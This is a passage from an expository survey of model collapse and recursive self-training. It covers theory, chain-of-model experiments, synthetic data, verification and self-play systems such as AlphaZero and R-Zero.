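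Limited samples introduce new random errors in every round, so the model never settles exactly on the outside source. The coin model gives the level at which gains and losses balance. These figures are for a sample of 100:

| Outside share | Outside examples per round | Expected diversity kept in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 17% |
| 1% | 1 | 66% |
| 10% | 10 | 95% |
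| 90% | 90 | 99% |

An average of one outside toss per round keeps about two thirds of the diversity that would otherwise disappear completely. This agrees with the observation in *The Deterministic Horizon* that even 1 percent of real data changes the outcome.

The number of outside examples matters here much more than their share. If each round has one outside toss and 9,999 from the model, an outside share of 0.01 percent, about two thirds of the diversity remains. As long as the share is small, k outside examples per round keep roughly 2k/(2k + 1) of the diversity, whatever the sample size. Rare cases again need many more outside examples. With one per round, a fact that appears in one outside example in a thousand would arrive about once every thousand rounds.

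The balance point may also explain some of the disagreement among theorists. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes some results that guarantee stability if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data stays high, and another in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. In the coin model, a fixed share of real data and a fixed sample size produce an error that levels off above zero. Whether that counts as collapse depends on how much lasting error one accepts. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines models that generate data by removing noise step by step. It shows errors building up over 20 generations with 10 percent fresh data and a stable result with 90 percent.

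### A shrinking share

Critics of the singularity hypothesis mostly worry that the share of training data from outside the model will keep falling as an AI takes over its own development. Even if that share approaches zero, the outside data may still correct the model's errors, depending on how quickly the share falls.

Number the rounds t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and assume unlimited samples again. The table compares a constant share with two that shrink to zero:

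| Outside share in round t | Error left after 1 round | After 9 rounds | After 99 rounds | In the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 90% | 39% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 2) | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 2)² | 75% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

If the outside share is 1/(t + 2) after t completed rounds, the model learns half from outside in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. These rounds multiply the error by ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so 1/(t + 1) of the original error remains after t rounds. This fraction goes to zero, so the model ends up matching the outside source even though almost none of its later training material came from there.

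With a share of 1/(t + 2)², the surviving fractions are ¾, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Their product after t rounds is (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)), which never falls below one half. A model that started at 70 percent heads would approach 60 percent and never reach 50.

If every share is below 100 percent, the error disappears exactly when the shares add up to infinity. This is because taking logarithms turns the product of surviving fractions into a sum, which is unbounded exactly when the sum of the shares is. As with the shrinking gains in Ord's singularity theorem, ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, while ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65.

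The share of outside material in the latest round is therefore a poor guide to how much error a model has left. On the 1/(t + 2) schedule, the model gets 1 percent of its material from outside in round 99 and has 1 percent of its original error left. A model that had used 1 percent in every round would still have 37 percent of its original error at that point.

### What limited samples add

A falling share of outside examples is more dangerous when samples are limited. Suppose the share falls as 1/(t + 2) and every round uses 100 examples. After about a hundred rounds, the model gets fewer than one outside example per round on average, and the number keeps falling. Random errors continue at the same rate, so the outside examples become too few to offset them, and expected diversity goes to zero even though the shares add up to infinity.

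Zenil and colleagues prove that two conditions together are enough for the model to converge on the outside source:

- The outside shares must add up to infinity, so that the starting error disappears.
- The number of outside examples per round, N × α, must grow without limit, so that the correction increasingly outweighs new sampling errors.

In their example, outside data makes up a share of 1/(t + 2) of a sample of (t + 2)² examples. In round 99, the model learns from 10,000 examples, of which about 100 come from outside. In round 999, it learns from a million, of which about 1,000 come from outside. The share has fallen from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but the amount of outside data has grown tenfold.

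The share of outside data can thus shrink toward zero even while the amount grows. In this example, the model takes in more outside information each round, but its own output grows faster. Under the theory, a critic would have much more reason to worry if the amount of outside data stayed the same or fell.

### How Zenil's argument changed

The early 2026 version of Zenil's paper reached a stronger conclusion. It presented a proof that a model collapses if the share of outside signal in its training shrinks toward zero, and concluded that the singularity hypothesis was "mathematically incompatible with sustained growth" if it meant fully autonomous imitation with current training methods. Under ideal conditions, however, a model that kept a constant minimum share of outside signal would converge on the truth. The result also did not apply to systems that learn under fixed rules.

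The main step of the proof followed the average of a model's outputs from one round to the next:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × true average + random error

The outside data pull the average back towards the truth. As α goes to zero, this pull weakens, and the average starts to drift like a random walk, further from the truth the longer it continues. The proof assumed that the random error stays the same size in every round, as it would with a fixed number of examples. Under that assumption the conclusion is correct, even on the 1/(t + 2) schedule. But if the number of examples grows fast enough from round to round, the random errors shrink faster than the pull weakens, and the average converges on the truth.

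By September 2026, Zenil and colleagues had revised the paper and called the requirement for a lasting minimum share too strong. The 1/(t + 2) schedule is their counterexample. They now state that they do not claim every self-training system collapses, and they offer no probability or date for a singularity.

The argument that copying does not improve a model has replaced the argument that collapse is inevitable. Zenil and colleagues point out that Good imagined a machine that was better at designing machines, not just one that could produce unlimited training material for its successor. Getting from the second to the first requires a test of which changes are improvements, and the test has to remain reliable as the system changes. Imitation includes no such test. It rewards agreement with the previous model and, as the example with 70 and 80 percent showed, resists a change for the better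 as much as a change for the worse.

This claim implies less damage than collapse, but the limit it describes is much harder to escape. A developer can avoid collapse with larger samples or a little outside data, but no sample size lets a model improve by copying itself. Zenil and colleagues say a system would refute their claim if it did nothing except match its own output, yet in changing fields kept making discoveries that outsiders could confirm.

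The revised argument rules out very little, because hardly anyone who expects an intelligence explosion thinks it would come from imitation alone. An AI that tests its code, or keeps only its best answers, is already learning from more than imitation.

### Gains without new information

A closed loop can also do more than copy, because a model can use its own judgements to select among its own examples.

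Suppose a model faces many questions, each with two possible answers. On 80 percent of the questions, it is right 70 percent of the time. On the other 20 percent, it is right only 30 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 62 percent. It answers every question three times, keeps the answer it gave at least twice, and trains a successor on the results. With enough samples, accuracy on the larger group of questions rises from 70 percent to 78, and over the next three generations to 88, 96 and more than 99. On the smaller group, it falls from 30 percent to 22, 12, 4 and less than 1.

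Overall accuracy climbs towards 80 percent without any outside signal, and then stops. By that point the model always gives the answer that the original model gave most often, right or wrong. A user could have got the same 80 percent from the original by asking each question many times and taking the most common answer, so the training added nothing new. The same training that raised accuracy also made the model lose the right answers to the smaller group of questions, which the original gave at least sometimes.

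A system can also get more out of a fixed set of observations by doing more computation. Zenil and colleagues took 48 binary sequences, each generated by a simple hidden rule, and tested how well several methods could predict the next 64 digits from the first 16. Methods that searched through possible rules improved when they could consider longer rules, even though they received no more digits. The best of them predicted 75 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 54 percent for a small neural network trained only to predict the next digit. The sequences were short and the rules came from a known list, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a large AI system could still get out of what it has already learned. But it does show that progress can continue for a time without new information. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, a theorem that limits the total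 information but not how well a system uses it.

Using a second model as the judge may not add much outside information. Zenil and colleagues compared how 26 language models predicted simple digit sequences and found that part of the models' errors correlated more strongly within a model family (0.47) than between families (0.29). They call this finding exploratory, but if it holds more widely, a judge from the same family as the model it judges would tend to approve the mistakes they share.

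Premise 3 therefore needs a small change. Without an outside signal, a model may improve for a while by making better use of what it already contains, but it has no dependable way to correct the errors it makes consistently, so the gains run out. Whether degradation follows depends on how much material each generation learns from and how it selects that material. The revised premise still supports the claim that a closed loop normally ends in a stall, but a capable system that had learned a great deal it did not yet use well might improve a lot before stalling.

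The research literature broadly fits this version. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement was stronger when the judge was better, with formal checkers the best judges and models assessing themselves the worst. But people still reviewed the outcomes in nearly all of the papers, so there is little direct evidence about fully closed loops.

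### What the coin model leaves out

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error in repeated self-training: limited samples, models that cannot represent what they are supposed to learn, and training procedures that fail to find the best fit. The coin model includes only the first, so real training could do more damage than the formula predicts.

The other two errors need not behave this way. Suppose a developer fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The first model loses the two peaks, even with unlimited data. But a successor of the same type can copy that bell curve perfectly, so the error does not grow unless something else changes, such as the model's design. A flaw in the training procedure is more worrying because it can push every generation in the same direction, so that the errors do not cancel out, as random errors partly do.

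A neural network also differs from the coin model because it generalises. In the coin model, anything missing from the sample becomes impossible. A language model gives some probability to sentences it has never seen, so it may preserve a rare pattern missing from one generation's sample, or replace it with something plausible but false. The formula does not predict which is more likely.

The assumption that each generation discards all earlier training material matters even more. Suppose a developer starts with 100 human examples, has each new model add 100 more, and trains the next model on everything collected so far. The human examples remain as a fixed outside signal, and nobody has to collect more. The newest examples make up a shrinking share of the collection, so the sampling errors they introduce shrink too. By the same calculation as before, the expected loss of diversity over all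 generations is about 0.6 percent. If the developer instead discards the old examples, half of the diversity is gone after 69 generations.

Developers also filter and reweight their training material. Zenil and colleagues note that a model trained on a selected collection learns to match the selection. If someone removes every wrong answer from a model's output, a model that perfectly matches what remains is always right. The training penalty is the same as in pure self-imitation, and the improvement comes entirely from the person or program that removed the wrong answers.

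In all of the theoretical models that include outside data, the best possible result is a perfect match with the outside source. If that source is human writing, the system can at best become as good as human writing. The theory can therefore describe how a system might keep or lose what people already know, but not how it might go beyond that.

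## Experiments in training models on their own output

The coin model leaves out much of how neural networks behave, so the theory needs testing on real ones. Since 2023, researchers have trained chains of models, each on the output of the one before, often to find out what will happen to AI as AI-written text fills the web. They found that over successive generations the models lost rare cases and diversity and their output grew more distorted, which they named model collapse.

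### A language model that learned from its own text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations. Each generation's text was as long as the original collection, and they ran the whole chain five times.

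The researchers measured the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as picking among 20 equally likely ones. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, the models got only slightly worse. However, these models also trained for twice as long, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

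The text samples look worse than the figures. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about church architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues thought repetition might be the cause, so they penalised models for repeating themselves. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

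Even so, the damaged models had kept most of what they had learned, since OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before training on any of the Wikipedia text. Starting every continuation from a real passage also helped them somewhat. But the model wrote each continuation by keeping several candidates and choosing a highly probable one, which removes unusual wording before the next model trains on it. Rare patterns would therefore disappear faster than under the plain random sampling of the coin model.

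### Image models that learned from their own pictures

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained each generation of models from scratch. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. Their main models were StyleGAN2, which generated faces and was first trained on 70,000 photographs, and a diffusion model that generated handwritten digits. They compared three kinds of training set: only synthetic images, synthetic images plus the original real ones, and synthetic images plus fresh real ones in every generation.

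Image models trained only on synthetic images produced worse and less varied images within five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces they produced grew stronger with each generation, and their digits were illegible by the tenth. Keeping the original photographs in the training data slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

Models trained on both synthetic and fresh real images settled at a steady level of quality. As in the theory of a fixed outside share, that level depended on the mix of real and synthetic images, not on the first model's quality. A modest number of synthetic images helped, because they carried information from real images that earlier models had been trained on. In simulations with bell curves, too much synthetic data made the result worse than training on the fresh data alone. The tolerable ratio of synthetic to real data shrank as the supply of real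 data grew.

Alemohammad and colleagues also varied how they selected the images used for further training. People who generate images tend to keep the best-looking ones, and most generators have a setting that favours typical, clean-looking results over variety. With this setting on, quality held up, but diversity fell even faster. The handwritten digits stayed readable but shrank towards one version of each digit, a decline that checking image quality alone would not have revealed.

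### Rare cases go first

Shumailov and colleagues divide model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about improbable events. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how far apart the stages are. The time before a word disappears from a chain of models' output is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. For models that fit a bell curve, the spread shrinks to nothing after about as many generations as there are examples in each. With a million examples per generation, late collapse would take about a million generations, but a word that occurred only once could disappear after one or two. For large training sets, the realistic danger from limited samples is losing rare knowledge.

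Other kinds of error do not follow this order. The cross-hatching appeared within a few generations because each generation reinforced a flaw in the image model. Later generations of Shumailov's language models lost rare material, writing more text to which the first model assigned a high probability. They also accumulated new errors, writing some text that the first model would almost never have produced.

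### Replacing the data or adding to it

The worst results come from chains in which each generation's output replaces all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. A new, untrained model then learned either from that collection alone or from all the stories so far, including the originals.

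The table gives the average loss on the original kind of story, using natural logarithms. A loss of 1.82 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 6, and a loss of 2.91 means about 1 in 18.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data replaced | Round 10, data replaced | Round 4, data accumulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 | 1.74 |
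| The same, favouring likely words | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | not reported | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | not reported | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | not reported | 1.59 |

Replacement harmed models of every size by a similar amount. For the second row, the models generated their stories with a setting that favours the most likely words, and the damage was far greater. By round 10, the typical probability of the correct token had fallen to about 1 in 19,000. Accumulation prevented the damage even with this setting.

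The models trained on accumulated data also had more to learn from, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried replacing the data each round with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The smallest model's loss still rose, to 2.18 by round 4, so the benefit came from keeping the older data and not just from having more data. They found the same ranking in an exactly solvable regression model. After 100 rounds, its error is 100 times the first-round level if data are replaced, about 5 times if each replacement is larger than the last, and 1.6 times if data accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65 times that level.

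Loss fell slightly under accumulation, which seems to reflect extra practice on the synthetic stories rather than the models improving themselves. In a side experiment with a fifth of the stories, the first model had a loss of 2.56, and accumulation lowered it to 2.28 by round 4. A model trained three times on the same original stories reached 1.99, which suggests that repeating the originals was better practice than adding synthetic stories.

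Results for images were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained another type of image generator on 200,000 photographs of celebrities. With replacement, it eventually produced only versions of a single face. With accumulation, its error still rose, though much more slowly, and it stopped generating details such as glasses. It could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them, so it could still represent them, but they had become too rare in the images it generated without one.

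These language models were tiny, and the accumulation runs lasted only about five rounds. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the largest more than 200 times the size of OPT-125m. They trained the models further on about 12,500 instruction-following examples and continued for ten rounds. At all three sizes, performance collapsed when they replaced the data and stayed stable when they accumulated it.

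### Which design resembles practice

Accumulating data is closer to what developers do than replacing it. The existing web remains available when a new model comes out, and training sets have grown. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

However, a developer may not have the resources to train on all the data. Kazdan and colleagues tested a third design, in which all data stay available but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Error rose more than with full accumulation but less than with replacement, and usually levelled off.

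This is consistent with the theory, even though the share of real data in each sample shrinks towards zero. The coin model eventually loses all its diversity if samples have a fixed size, the share of real data falls as 1/(t + 2), and the rest comes from the latest model. In Kazdan's design, the rest comes from every earlier model, and the first few are still close to the original. A coin model trained on 100 tosses drawn in this way ends up only about 2 percent less diverse than the original sample, compared with 0.6 percent if it is trained on the whole collection.

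This suggests that a self-improving AI could avoid lasting degradation by keeping the human text it started with, which would take few resources to store. That text would not give the system any new information, though.

### Whether a little synthetic data stops progress

Other research examines how synthetic data affects scaling, the tendency of models to improve as they train on more data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) proved for a regression model that even one synthetic example per thousand can stop the model from improving as the training set grows.

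The coin model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is learning how often a fair coin lands heads, but one toss in every thousand comes from a faulty copy that lands heads 70 percent of the time. More tosses reduce the random error in the model's estimate but not the bias, so the estimate approaches 50.02 percent instead of 50 percent.

This is a stall, and it can occur in a single round of training. A stalled model can still be very good, because an error of 0.02 percentage points would rarely matter. The practical question is how high the floor is and whether models come near it.

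*Strong Model Collapse* also includes tests on language models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) cites a result with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, in which making 1 percent of the training data synthetic was enough to cause collapse. In the 2025 paper's own larger pre-training experiments, loss fell significantly faster on a mix of natural text and web pages rephrased by a model than on natural text alone, with no sign of degradation at foreseeable scales. But textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text.

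The likely reason is that the facts in a rephrased page come from its original author, and the model supplies only the wording. In a synthetic textbook, the model supplies the facts as well as the wording, so its gaps and mistakes enter the training data.

Developers of open training data already rely on rephrasing. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens, about a thousand times the size of TinyStories. A model produced all of it by rephrasing existing pages, and the recipe mixes it with original web text to avoid collapse.

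A training set can also be entirely synthetic without forming a closed loop. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated all of TinyStories, and very small models trained on it can write simple, coherent English. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic recipe for large language models. In such cases, what a model learns depends on what the generating model had learned. Training becomes harmful in the chain experiments when each model learns from the previous model's output without returning to the original data.

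Whether synthetic data helps also depends on how much real data there is. Kazdan and colleagues found that a small amount of synthetic data reduced error when real data were scarce, but any amount increased error when real data were plentiful. A developer with abundant human text might therefore make its model slightly worse by adding AI text, while a developer in a field with few examples might improve its model.

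### Disagreement about what counts as collapse

Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. One requires error to grow without limit. Another counts any increase in error compared with training on real data alone, so a model could be better than its predecessor and still count as collapsed. The others refer to a catastrophic increase in error, the disappearance of nearly all variety, a change in how error falls as data grow, the loss or merging of whole categories, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of invented material.

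Researchers can draw different conclusions from the same data. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, a face generator trained on its original photographs plus synthetic ones added in each round. The distance between its output and real faces doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real images only delays the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulating data avoids collapse. Each conclusion describes only part of the result, because quality fell before it stabilised.

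The Wikipedia experiment is similarly ambiguous. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, an early version of the paper shows perplexity rising, then falling somewhat, and settling at 12.5 to 50 percent above its starting level. This is a real loss in performance, but the model is far from useless.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic forecasts depend on unrealistic designs, above all on discarding old data, and that the loss of rare cases deserves more attention. Several of them also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they are not neutral, but their conclusion fits the other groups' results, including Shumailov's finding that keeping 10 percent of the original text left only minor damage.

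The stronger reading remains common in writing about self-improvement. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) treat collapse as a separate obstacle that would affect even an AI with a perfect understanding of itself. They are right that self-knowledge cannot restore information that has disappeared from the training data, but an AI that understood itself well could prevent the loss by keeping the data.

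*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proposes one theory for self-training and other cases in which networks lose what they have learned. It counts any change in a model's predictions during training on its own output as forgetting, because that output contains nothing new to the model and so should leave its predictions the same. This makes degradation inevitable by definition, and the paper itself calls the explanation tautological. The definition helps detect change but does not distinguish harm from improvement. The model in the earlier example, which raised its accuracy from 62 to 80 percent by keeping its most common answers, would also count as having forgotten.

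*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes a more specific prediction about how quickly training data must grow from one generation to the next to prevent collapse. If the fitting method has a consistent bias, the data must grow faster than random error alone would require. This agrees with the experiments in which models that favoured typical output collapsed much sooner.

### Filtering and checking

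Most of the chain experiments passed on whatever the model produced. Developers usually select their training material, and selection can reverse the result.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time, and a checker accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 91 percent are right. A successor that learns to match them will be right 91 percent of the time, and after another round of the same checking, the next will be right 98 percent of the time. Even a mediocre checker raises accuracy if it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If it accepted both at the same rate, accuracy would stay at 70 percent, and if it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate, accuracy would fall.

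Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that scaling up with synthetic data requires verification, and they propose a measure that correlates strongly with the resulting model's performance. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin and colleagues (2025) draw on boosting, a technique that combines many learners of limited accuracy into an arbitrarily good one. In their experiments, models improved more when labelling effort went to the hardest examples. Both results fit the survey by Chen and colleagues, which found that self-training works in code and mathematics, where answers can be checked, and degrades elsewhere.

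Models also filter text that people wrote. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), describes how the makers of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages, had a Llama model rate pages for educational value. They trained a smaller program on the ratings and used it to cut 1.3 trillion tokens to 280 billion. Models trained on the smaller set scored 12 percent higher on a broad set of exam questions and 24 percent higher on a science test.

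A model's judgement can thus improve training even when no person reviews each page, though the pages here still came from outside the model. The filter also discarded almost four fifths of the text. Filtering keeps out bad material more reliably than it preserves rare material. If the rating model undervalued an unusual subject, much of the web's text about it would be lost, and general exam scores would be unlikely to show the loss.

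### AI text on the web

A similar loop forms on the public web when models generate text and images, people post them, and developers collect them to train new models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that models from different companies can influence each other this way without anyone intending it.

At least for images, model output has already entered training data. Alemohammad and colleagues found pictures from several older generators, including StyleGAN and DALL-E, in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers have used to train popular image models. These examples do not show what share of the dataset was generated or how it affected the models trained on it.

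The accumulation experiments are the closest laboratory comparison to the web, and in some ways they are harsher. They included no new human text after the first round, and nobody sorted the output, whereas people on the web continue to write and often choose and edit what they post. But the experiments were milder in that the amount of synthetic text rose by the same amount each round, while on the web it could grow faster. If it did, and developers trained on random samples, old human text would make up a rapidly shrinking part of each sample.

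In Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, the AI researcher Pablo Villalobos expects the filters that already remove spam to remove low-quality AI text too. That seems plausible for text that is obviously bad. Filters would be less effective against text that is fluent but wrong, and they couldn't restore the rare facts that AI text leaves out.

Shumailov and colleagues see no clear way to track AI-written text at scale. They expect developers who collected web data before language models were in wide use to have a first-mover advantage. Hidden watermarks could help identify AI output, but Alemohammad and colleagues warn that a chain of models might amplify the watermarks, as it amplified the cross-hatching.

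The same difficulty makes the effect on large models hard to measure. A direct test would train one model on a collection of pages and another on the same pages with the AI text removed, which requires knowing which text AI wrote. The fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss is evidence against serious harm so far, because AI text was spreading during the same years, but better methods and more computing power could have hidden a small negative effect.

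### Conditions for degradation, a stall or neither

The experiments separate the three outcomes fairly well, apart from some differences between text and images.

| Training arrangement | What happened | Kind of decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each model learns only from its predecessor | Error rose and rare cases disappeared | Degradation |
| The same, favouring typical output | Variety disappeared faster, though images could still look good | Degradation |
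| Original data kept and synthetic data added | Language models stayed stable; image models got worse, and in one case then levelled off | None for text, limited degradation for images |
| The same, with training samples of fixed size | Error usually settled at a higher level | Limited degradation, then a stall |
| A small, constant share of flawed synthetic data | In theory, more data stopped helping | Stall |
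| Enough fresh real data in every round | Quality settled at a level set by the mix | No continuing degradation |
| One round on rephrased and natural text | Models learned faster | None |

Continuing degradation appears only in the first two rows, where each model loses access to the original data and nothing checks the output. To decline in this way, a self-improving AI would have to discard its human data, or let it become a negligible part of training, and also fail to test its successors against anything older than their immediate predecessor. A stall is harder to rule out, because although keeping the original data preserved what the models had learned, they gained less from training on their synthetic stories than from training on the real ones a second and third time.

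## Learning from rules, proof checkers and tests instead of human data

Keeping human text in the training data protects a model from losing what it has learned, but the model also needs an outside signal that distinguishes better output from worse if it is to keep improving. Proof checkers, test suites and the rules of a game can provide that signal, even for output that no human has seen.

### Three kinds of loop

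Zenil and colleagues distinguish three kinds of loop by what decides whether a change is an improvement:

- In a *closed* loop, the current model writes the examples and its successor learns mainly to match them.
- In an *externally evaluated* loop, the model may still write nearly all the examples, but a set of rules, a test or a measurement decides which ones succeed.
- In a *mechanism-seeking* loop, the system proposes an explicit explanation, such as an equation or a program, derives consequences that its data did not already contain, and checks them.

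Suppose three systems start from the same records of swinging pendulums. The closed system writes more records that look like the originals. The externally evaluated system predicts swing times for measured pendulums left out of its training data, and learns from its errors. The mechanism-seeking system proposes that swing time is proportional to the square root of length. If so, a pendulum four times as long should take twice as long to swing, even if the records include no pendulum of that length. The system can test this by timing one.

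The same neural network could take part in all three, but only the closed loop lacks an outside signal, which is the condition in premise 3 of the decline argument. Yang and colleagues define "self-improvement" as improvement without continuous human supervision. This allows for outside verifiers, so the term does not imply a closed loop.

### How AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaZero, the game-playing program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, is a clear case of an externally evaluated loop. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces two things: a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training works as follows:

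1. The network starts with random settings, so its first moves and estimates are almost arbitrary.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead through sequences of legal moves. It spends most of its time on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far in the search.
3. The program picks a move, favouring those it explored most. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
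4. The rules determine the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the proportions in the search, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
6. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 5 percent, but the search finds that the move forces checkmate and spends 90 percent of its time on it. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move towards 90 percent. In later games, the network gives such moves a higher probability before any search, so the same amount of searching can reach further ahead. If the network estimated a position's value at 0.4 and the player went on to lose, training would pull the estimate down towards −1, the score for a loss.

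The program creates every game it learns from, but the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. Even random play sometimes ends in checkmate, so the rules provide a usable signal from the start. If step 4 used the network's own estimate instead of the actual result, no outside result would correct the network, and it could keep misjudging some type of position indefinitely.

### Language models and checkable answers

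Language models can learn in a similar way through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe the standard form. The training set contains problems x and correct answers y*, but no worked solutions. The model writes its own reasoning and an answer y, and a program compares y with y*. Training aims to maximise

average reward = average of r(y, y*) over the problems and the model's attempts

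where r is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike imitation, this does not penalise a model for reasoning differently from people, provided the answer is right.

A common way to train the model is to compare several of its attempts at the same problem. If three of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.375. Each correct attempt is 0.625 above the average, so training makes its text more likely, and each wrong attempt is 0.375 below, so its text becomes less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

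The model therefore needs problems it can solve only some of the time. As it improves, more of the existing problems become too easy, and people have to write harder ones. Zhao and colleagues expect human-written tasks to offer little to a system that has surpassed human intelligence, which is one reason to let models set their own tasks.

### Models that set their own problems

In Zhao's system, one model both proposes and solves programming tasks, and a Python interpreter checks them. Each task has a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double a number and add 1, so that an input of 5 gives 11. The model then practises three kinds of reasoning:

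- deduction, which means predicting the output 11 from the program and the input 5;
- abduction, which means finding an input that makes the program return 11;
- induction, which means writing the program from examples such as 5 → 11 and 2 → 5. The solution must also work on examples that the model has not seen.

The interpreter runs each proposed program and rejects any that fails or gives different results on two runs. It records the correct output for the rest. The proposer gets no reward for a task the solver always or never completes. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a task the solver completes one time in four earns 0.75.

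The researchers supplied a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the model's score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had practised only on code. Learning from one kind of checkable task can therefore help with another, though the tests covered only subjects with clear right answers.

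The gains depended on the starting model. Related models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tasks like those in training, the smallest levelled off at around 200 training steps, while the larger two were still improving. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-selected problems.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removes the interpreter. It uses two copies of a model. One copy, the challenger, writes problems at the edge of the other's ability, and the other, the solver, learns to answer them. Since nobody provides correct answers, the system treats the solver's most common answer to each problem as correct. The table shows the paper's reported test scores for two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The overall average combines mathematics with three tests of general reasoning.

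| Stage | 4B, mathematics | 4B, overall | 8B, mathematics | 8B, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 42.6 | 27.1 | 49.2 | 34.5 |
| Trained on problems from an untrained challenger | 44.4 | 30.8 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 34.3 | 53.4 | 37.9 |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 34.6 | 54.7 | 38.7 |

The first round accounts for 95 percent of the smaller model's overall gain and 81 percent of the larger one's. The smaller model's overall score fell slightly in the third round. This pattern resembles the earlier example of a closed loop that trained on its own most common answers, improved for a while and then stopped. But three rounds are too few to show where R-Zero would stop, and both models were still improving slowly in mathematics.

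Both systems also started from models already trained on an enormous amount of human text. "Zero data" in the titles means that the later training used no human-written problems or answers, so the results do not show that a model could learn language or general knowledge without human data.

### Task generators that narrow

Checking answers externally does not guarantee a good supply of problems. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reviews several of these systems, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, and describes a pattern of rapid early gains followed by instability and collapse within a few rounds. It attributes the later failures to the models that write the problems, which drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks.

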